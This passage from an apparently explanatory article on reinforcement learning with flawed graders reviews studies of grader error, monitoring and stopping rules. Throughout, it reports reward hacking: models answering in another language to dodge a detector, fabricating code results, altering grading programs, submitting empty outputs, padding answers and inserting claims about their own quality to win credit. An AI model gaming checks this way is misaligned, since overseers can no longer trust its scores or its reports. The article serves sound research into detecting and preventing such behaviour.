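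Besides the gains in law and finance, this raised both models' HealthBench scores. The smaller model, Qwen3-4B, went from 46.2% to 49.7%. In blind comparisons of 100 pairs of its medical answers, experts preferred the version trained with the method 72 times and the other version 9 times.

Dropping the same proportion of criteria at random lowered the smaller model's score to 43.1%, so it matters which criteria are dropped. The threshold also matters, and users will probably need to tune it. At 40%, the method dropped only 1.6% of criteria and the score rose by half a point, while at 70% it dropped 25.8% and the score fell below the original.

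The method adds less than 3% to training time, according to the paper. That figure is relative to an ordinary rubric reward that also used five verdicts per criterion, so a designer who now collects one verdict per criterion should expect to need five times as many.

The paper's claim of more than 95% agreement with experts needs more caution. For this comparison, experts could label a criterion "drop" as well as met or not met, and the method was counted as agreeing when it dropped the same ones. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, verdicts that contradicted the experts fell from 27.8% of all items to 1.8%. But the method dropped only about 15% of items, so even if every dropped verdict had been wrong, nearly 13% of all items should still have had wrong verdicts.

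Either the expert labels or the verdicts must therefore have changed between the two comparisons. The share of items that experts marked as met also varied slightly with the judge, although the items were supposed to be the same. This may be because the experts could see the verdicts they were checking. The blind comparisons of finished answers are better evidence that the method works.

### A reporting checklist

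Gupta and Joshi propose a list of what researchers should report about a grader. It doesn't include how often the experts agreed with one another, which readers also need in order to interpret the error rates. A shortened version, with that addition, would be:

- The grader's name, version and settings, including how it extracts answers and whether it marks criteria one at a time.
- The grader used for the final evaluation, if it is a different one.
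- False-positive and false-negative rates, or J, with margins of error, on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.
- How often experts agreed with one another on the same outputs.
- Whether the errors look random or follow a pattern, such as a phrase or a format.
- Results on outputs designed to fool the grader, if it is a model.
- The share of outputs for which the grader returned no valid verdict.
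- How many answer keys or labels someone audited, and how many were wrong.
- A more trusted grader's scores alongside the training reward, for both the best and the final version of the model.
- The number of training runs and how much their results varied.

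## Training against a grader and knowing when to stop

Two graders with the same error rates before training can affect training very differently. Random errors mostly slow learning. But if the errors are exploitable, meaning the model can learn to trigger them, its score can keep rising while its work stops improving or gets much worse.

### Random errors mostly slow learning

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics problems, with wrong answers rewarded instead of right ones on 40% of them. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%. With correct rewards it reached 75.85%.

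The model probably still learned because the errors had little in common. The 40% of problems that were flipped pushed it toward many unrelated mistakes, while the other 60% all pushed it toward sound methods. Subtracting 40% from 60% gives a rough estimate of the net push toward sound methods, which is a fifth of normal. With half of the problems flipped, the estimate is zero, and the model didn't learn in that version.

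A designer shouldn't take 40% as a safe level, because Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study with only 30% of problems flipped. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that a model's tolerance of bad rewards depends on how good it already is at the task. Qwen2.5 may also have benefited from memorizing benchmark problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that its gains from noisy or random rewards don't carry over to Llama or OLMo, two other model families. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, a mathematical version of Qwen2.5 could complete 54.60% of them, against 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. A model wouldn't have memorized a law firm's private contracts, so it would not have this advantage when working on them.

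How the errors are distributed also matters. In a coding experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, flipping every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than two points, but flipping the rewards of 10% of individual outputs lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Judge models can err on one output and not the next, so the larger loss is probably the better guide to their effect. If the training budget is fixed, slower learning also means a worse final model.

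Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured the damage from wrong answer keys by using a model's own wrong answers as the keys. They found no safe threshold, and the average loss in score on five mathematics tests grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points with 100%.

### Errors that a model can learn to produce

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested how different kinds of grader error affect training by adding errors to a perfect grader. The tasks were arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so the researchers always knew the true accuracy. Training with the perfect grader raised the accuracy of their two small models from about 20% to about 90%.

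| Planted error | What happened |
|---|---|
| Random flips | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers written in a common format | Slower learning, until the model changed format |
| Rejects right answers written in English | A longer delay |
| Accepts answers that are close enough | Accuracy stopped rising early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stopped rising early |
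| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy fell almost to zero |

False negatives did surprisingly little lasting damage, because a model can learn to avoid them. When the grader rejected answers in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other added repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic, although no user would have wanted either habit.

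By about step 50, the "close enough" grader was passing nearly every wrong answer. Almost all the outputs in a group then got the same score, which left GRPO with nothing to learn from. The two keywords had different effects because of the text the model wrote with them. A model could open with "Certainly" and still do the sum correctly, but a model rewarded for "python" learned to write code it couldn't run and then make up the result.

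Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a pattern, which is the average advantage that outputs containing it would get from a perfect grader:

C = (sum of true advantages of outputs with the pattern) / (number of those outputs)

Suppose half the outputs in every group are correct, so each correct output has a true advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. If a phrase appears in 20 outputs and 14 of them are correct, C, the average true advantage of those 20 outputs, is (14 − 6)/20 = +0.4. If only 4 are correct, C is −0.6. When the grader wrongly rewarded a common pattern, accuracy tended to level off if C was positive and collapse if it was negative. Rare patterns with a negative C usually died out, while rare patterns with a positive C could spread along with the correct answers.

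A designer can calculate C from expert labels collected before training, as long as some prompts have several labeled outputs. Disclaimers, headings and long lists of authorities are good patterns to try, but the calculation only covers patterns that somebody thinks of.

A grader with a lower error rate can produce a worse model. The "close enough" grader accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low. When the researchers made it accept errors on only one side, the grader made fewer mistakes at first, but the final models were worse, especially the larger one. All the remaining mistakes pushed the model in the same direction. A checker for financial forecasts that accepts overestimates but not underestimates could have the same effect.

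These experiments used simple arithmetic and artificial errors. Real graders have also failed in training, according to Gupta and Joshi. In some experiments, models altered the programs that graded them, and in others they learned to submit empty outputs that a judge accepted. The grader should therefore run where the model can't change it, and a program should reject empty outputs before they reach the judge.

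### Loose tests that raised only the score

Some false positives follow a pattern but give the model nothing it can use elsewhere. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks. Five runs used the roughly three original tests per task as the reward, and five more used about a hundred automatically generated tests per task.

The loose original tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points. On new tasks, models trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.2 points higher than those trained with the original tests, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75 points on the difference. The difference also stayed below Zhang's preset threshold of 1.5 points in two other families of small models.

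The untrained model already wrote the kinds of wrong program that the loose tests accepted, and training didn't make them more common, even in a run twice as long. In the largest category of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so there was apparently no general trick to learn. Zhang inspected the false positives and found that about half were real bugs and the rest came from problems with the test suites.

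This seems to contradict the Arctic-SWE experiment, in which stronger tests produced a better model. Repairs to real software may offer more reusable shortcuts, such as silencing an error, than short exercises do. The two studies also used different models and lengths of training, so it is hard to be sure what explains the difference.

Zhang's audit is worth copying. Before training, Zhang ran 16 sample programs per task through both sets of tests and counted those that passed only the original tests. These counts predicted which tasks would reward wrong code during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the undeserved reward.

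### The Scale AI study

Rubric judges make mistakes that a model in training can more easily learn to exploit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked these mistakes through training at Scale AI. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. Every prompt had its own weighted rubric. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

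A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but never supplied a reward. Before training, the researchers compared each judge's verdicts with the panel's majority vote:

| Judge and field | Agreed with panel | Wrongly credited | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
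| Strong, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

The study labels the last two columns false-positive and false-negative rates, but each row adds up to about 100%, so they are shares of all criteria rather than of the unmet and met criteria respectively. In a separate analysis, the untrained model met about 29% of the medical criteria by weight. On that basis, the weak judge credited roughly 15% of the unmet medical criteria (10.3/71) and rejected 23% of the met ones (6.8/29). It was therefore more likely to reject a met criterion than to credit an unmet one, although the table makes it look lenient. The survey's figures for a weak judge in science, 19.8% and 4.4%, come from this table and need the same conversion.

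During training, the panel marked the model's answers to 300 held-out prompts every 25 steps. The researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had started to credit since the previous check, and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

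These are shares of new credits, which probably include many borderline criteria on which the judge gives different verdicts from one check to the next, so the 39% doesn't mean that 39% of all credit was wrong. The rise is more informative because it shows that later training increasingly taught the model to satisfy the judge alone. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed almost the same rise in medicine, so increasing model size didn't solve the problem.

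Training against the weak judge still improved the model. The panel's score for the medical run rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The training judge's score kept rising nearly to the end, so it did not show when the improvement had stopped.

The difference between the two judges had looked much smaller in an ordinary test on a separate set of answers marked by human experts. In medicine, the weak judge's macro F1 was 76.3 and the strong judge's was 80.2. The panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9, so they matched the experts only about as well as the strong judge did. The panel's unanimous verdicts are therefore useful evidence of a mistake, but they don't prove one.

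A language model sorted the 53,447 wrong credits from all four runs into three types. The examples here are invented:

| Type | Share | Criterion | Answer that gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only part of the requirement | 36.0% | Tells the patient to stop ibuprofen and explains the bleeding risk | Tells the patient to stop ibuprofen |
| Something implied but not stated | 34.6% | States that the infection is viral | Says antibiotics won't help |
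| Something similar but less precise | 29.4% | Recommends a repeat reading within a month | Recommends monitoring blood pressure |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in almost the same proportions, which hardly changed during training. A designer can therefore look for all three types before training starts. Splitting bundled criteria should help with the largest group, provided each part deserves credit by itself.

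### When the judge is right and the answers get worse

The strong judge's medical run had a different problem. With the rubric, the three panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. They rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
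| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This result may be partly due to the judges' instructions, which were to pay special attention to false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. These instructions are sensible for medicine, but they count against the kind of answer that rubric training tends to produce. No clinician read the answers, and each configuration was trained only once.

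Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics left out too many faults. It is much harder to list every way an answer could go wrong than to list what it should include. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something in the answer, and less than 9% was for being correct or avoiding something. After training, the model met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, but the share it met of the criteria for correctness and avoidance fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims.

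*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the ProRubric study, instead attributes the loss of appropriateness to the weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for a serious omission with many minor points. Its best evidence is that combining the same medical criteria differently recovered between a third and two-fifths of that loss.

That experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations. A judge that gives one rating for a whole rubric, or one verdict for a group of criteria, can mark an answer down for a fault that no criterion mentions. Combining the criteria in the new way may therefore have led the judge to apply some of the standards missing from the rubric.

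In the ProRubric study, adding a needless high-risk test to an answer barely changed its weighted-sum reward (+0.3 points), because no criterion forbade it. The same edit lowered the reward by 5.8 points under ProRubric, which adds clauses naming such faults.

A better experiment would have one judge mark every criterion separately, then let a program combine the marks. Four sets of runs would be enough:

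| | Weighted sum | All-or-nothing groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original criteria | Run A | Run B |
| Original criteria plus penalties for false claims, padding and needless tests | Run C | Run D |

Clinicians would compare each trained model's answers with the untrained model's, without knowing which was which. If B but not C recovered most of the quality, the sum would be the main cause; if C but not B did, the missing penalties would be. If only D did, designers would need to fix both. Each setup would need runs with several random seeds, because one lucky run could reverse the conclusion.

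Both explanations are probably partly right. A designer can add penalties and change the formula without waiting for the experiment, because both changes cost little compared with a failed training run.

### Credit for missing content

Judges sometimes credit an answer for things it doesn't contain. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, call this "vacuous credit". In their example, a patient with a stent asks how often to go for checkups and whether that depends on the region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

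To measure how often judges credit general statements that don't meet the criterion, researchers took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited in training. GPT-5.5 deleted everything that met the relevant criterion and left the general statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini credited 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted general statements instead, GPT-4o-mini still credited 93.1% of the answers and GPT-5.4-mini credited 95.0%. GPT-5.5 may have left in some of the required content by mistake, so the true rates of undeserved credit could be a little lower than 82.0% and 69.8%.

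A designer can easily repeat this deletion test before training by removing the dose from a medical answer, or the termination date from a contract summary, and checking whether the judge's score drops.

An answer can also earn credit by including claims about its own quality. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a model trained on science questions. The model was first trained to copy answers from a stronger model that had access to the rubrics, then trained against a judge. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its responses for claims about their own quality or about meeting the rubric. One response got full marks even though it left out the required derivation. It included claims that it was at least 7,000 words long and met the criteria.

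The researchers had the same judge mark the flagged responses again with an instruction to ignore such claims, and the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A better prompt for the judge would have caught much of the problem, but someone first had to find it by reading the responses.

### What to monitor during training

The training reward can't reveal these problems, so a designer needs other measurements:

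| Measurement | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A second grader that never supplies rewards | Credit that only the training judge gives | Faults in the rubric, and mistakes both graders make |
| Blind comparisons by experts | Answers that score well but are worse | Rare dangerous errors |
| Answer length | Padding | Short, misleading answers |
| Self-internalization gap | When the model stops learning what the rubric asks for | Faults in the rubric |

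The second grader should come from a different model family and mark a fixed set of held-out prompts. In the Scale AI study, 300 prompts were enough to show the panel's score leveling off while the training reward rose. But the second grader can be fooled too. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a model trained against judges that reasoned at length learned to write answers that also fooled the more trusted judge used for evaluation.

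Experts should therefore compare answers from the trained and untrained models in random order, without seeing the rubric. If there is no real difference, they will prefer the trained model in about 50 of 100 pairs, with a standard error of 5, so a 60 to 40 split would be reasonable evidence of a change. A sample this size can easily miss rare mistakes. If 1% of answers contain a dangerous error, there is a 37% chance that 100 answers will include none. A search for known dangers, such as doses above a drug's limit, should cover many more answers.

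Answer length is the easiest signal to measure but the hardest to interpret. Medical answers became 4.1 times as long under Scale AI's weak judge and 2.8 times as long under its strong one, even though the panel's score kept improving with the strong judge. A sudden increase in length is a reason to read some answers. The ProRubric experiments found that a length limit alone won't repair the reward.

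Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measurement that needs no second judge, the self-internalization gap. It compares how the model writes with and without the rubric in front of it. The model first writes several answers while it can see the rubric. The program then calculates how likely the same model would be to write those answers from the prompt alone:

gap = average over answers of [ln p(answer given the prompt) − ln p(answer given the prompt and rubric)] / number of tokens

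If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric in the prompt and 0.4 without it, the log-probability gap is ln 0.4 − ln 0.5 = −0.22. A gap closer to zero means that the model has learned to answer without the rubric more as it does with it. If the model starts exploiting the judge instead, the gap should stop shrinking.

The gap followed the panel's score closely in all four main runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. In three medical runs with the weak judge, the model version with the best gap scored at most 0.13 points, on a scale of 100, below the version the panel scored highest. The version with the highest training reward scored 0.45 to 1.81 points below it. Choosing by the gap instead of by training reward would therefore have made a fairly small difference, and the evidence comes from one research group and one model family.

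The gap also doesn't show whether a rubric is good. With the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the untrained model's medical answers when it judged without the rubric. The gap is an easy way to decide when to run a more demanding check.

### A stopping rule

It is best to fix the rule before training, because a rising reward makes it tempting to continue. A reasonable routine would be:

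1. Choose the held-out prompts, the second grader and the experts. Measure the untrained model with all of them.
2. Run the second grader early, for example at steps 10 and 25, and then every 25 or 50 steps.
3. Have experts compare answers at the first sign of trouble, and at least once even if there is none.
4. Stop if the second grader gives no new best score in three checks in a row, or if experts prefer the untrained model.
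5. Go back to the best earlier version, and test it on prompts that played no part in choosing it.

The early checks matter because training against a rubric can quickly make a model worse. In a repeat of the ProRubric study's weighted-sum runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps. A designer who did not check until step 200 would have missed most of the decline.

Other problems take longer to appear. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which models took between 68 and 478 steps to start exploiting biases that researchers had planted in a judge. A short trial run without problems is therefore weak evidence that a long one will avoid them. A single full run isn't conclusive either, because in another experiment they cite, 5 of 10 runs collapsed even though the runs differed only in their random seeds.

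The HealthBench scores from Scale AI's two medical runs, out of 100, show how the rule would work:

| Step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 250 | 29.1 | 30.7 |
| 300 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 400 | 28.0 | 31.3 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

With a check every 50 steps, the weak judge's run would stop at step 350, and the designer would keep the version from step 200. The strong judge's run would continue to the end, and its best version would be from step 350. But HealthBench also uses rubrics, and the panel, judging without a rubric, liked the answers from the strong judge's run less. The second grader alone would have approved that run, so the experts need the power to stop a run.

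### Remedies tested in training

Stopping early limits the damage but doesn't improve the grader. Researchers have tested several remedies in training, mostly on small models. Of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 used a Qwen model, and few trained models had more than 32 billion parameters. Only seven studies tested a defense against exploitable errors during training.

Using a stronger judge is the option with the most direct evidence behind it. In Scale AI's runs, a stronger judge kept the new credits it gave wrongly from increasing and cut the loss in overall quality by more than half. Some loss remained because the stronger judge applied the same incomplete rubrics.

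Another option is to use an accurate grader for some of the steps. Egashira and colleagues found that using one for every tenth step was enough to make accuracy rise again where it had leveled off, but preventing the collapse required using it for every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the pattern that fooled the faulty grader, but learned to combine it with right answers. At 256 outputs per step, using the accurate grader for every tenth step of a 500-step run requires 12,800 grades. A company could buy that many from an expensive judge model, but probably not from physicians.

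Developers can also train the judge on outputs that have fooled it. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, this cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 over ten runs. Most of these studies have fewer runs, but all ten used the same pairing of judge and trained model. A new search still found outputs that fooled the improved judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time, so developers need to repeat the process.

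In Fan and Yoon's method, the judge gives each criterion three scores, for whether the answer satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required content and whether evidence supports it, and only the lowest score counts. Removing these evidence checks from the full method lowered accuracy on the hard part of HealthBench by 1.22 points, but with one run per configuration, a difference that small could be chance. For the same model, a variant of GRPO without any of their changes scored slightly higher than the full method, 13.28% against 13.02%.

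Wang and colleagues prepare the model for rubric training with on-policy distillation. The model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that a stronger model, which can see the rubric, assigns to each next word. After the same rubric training, a keyword search flagged 1.7% of the distilled model's science responses for empty claims, compared with 75.2% for a model that had started by copying finished answers. Regrading the flagged responses lowered the distilled model's score by only 0.005.

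The advantage was smaller in their main comparison, which used a different judge. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the new preparation scored 0.829 in science, against 0.815 for copying. The gap was wider on HealthBench, at 0.673 against 0.607. The judge had to quote the text that earned each content-based credit, and the researchers checked that the quotations appeared in the answer. They used this rule only for evaluation, so nobody yet knows how well it would work as a training reward. It is still easy to add, and a program can check the quotations with very little computation.
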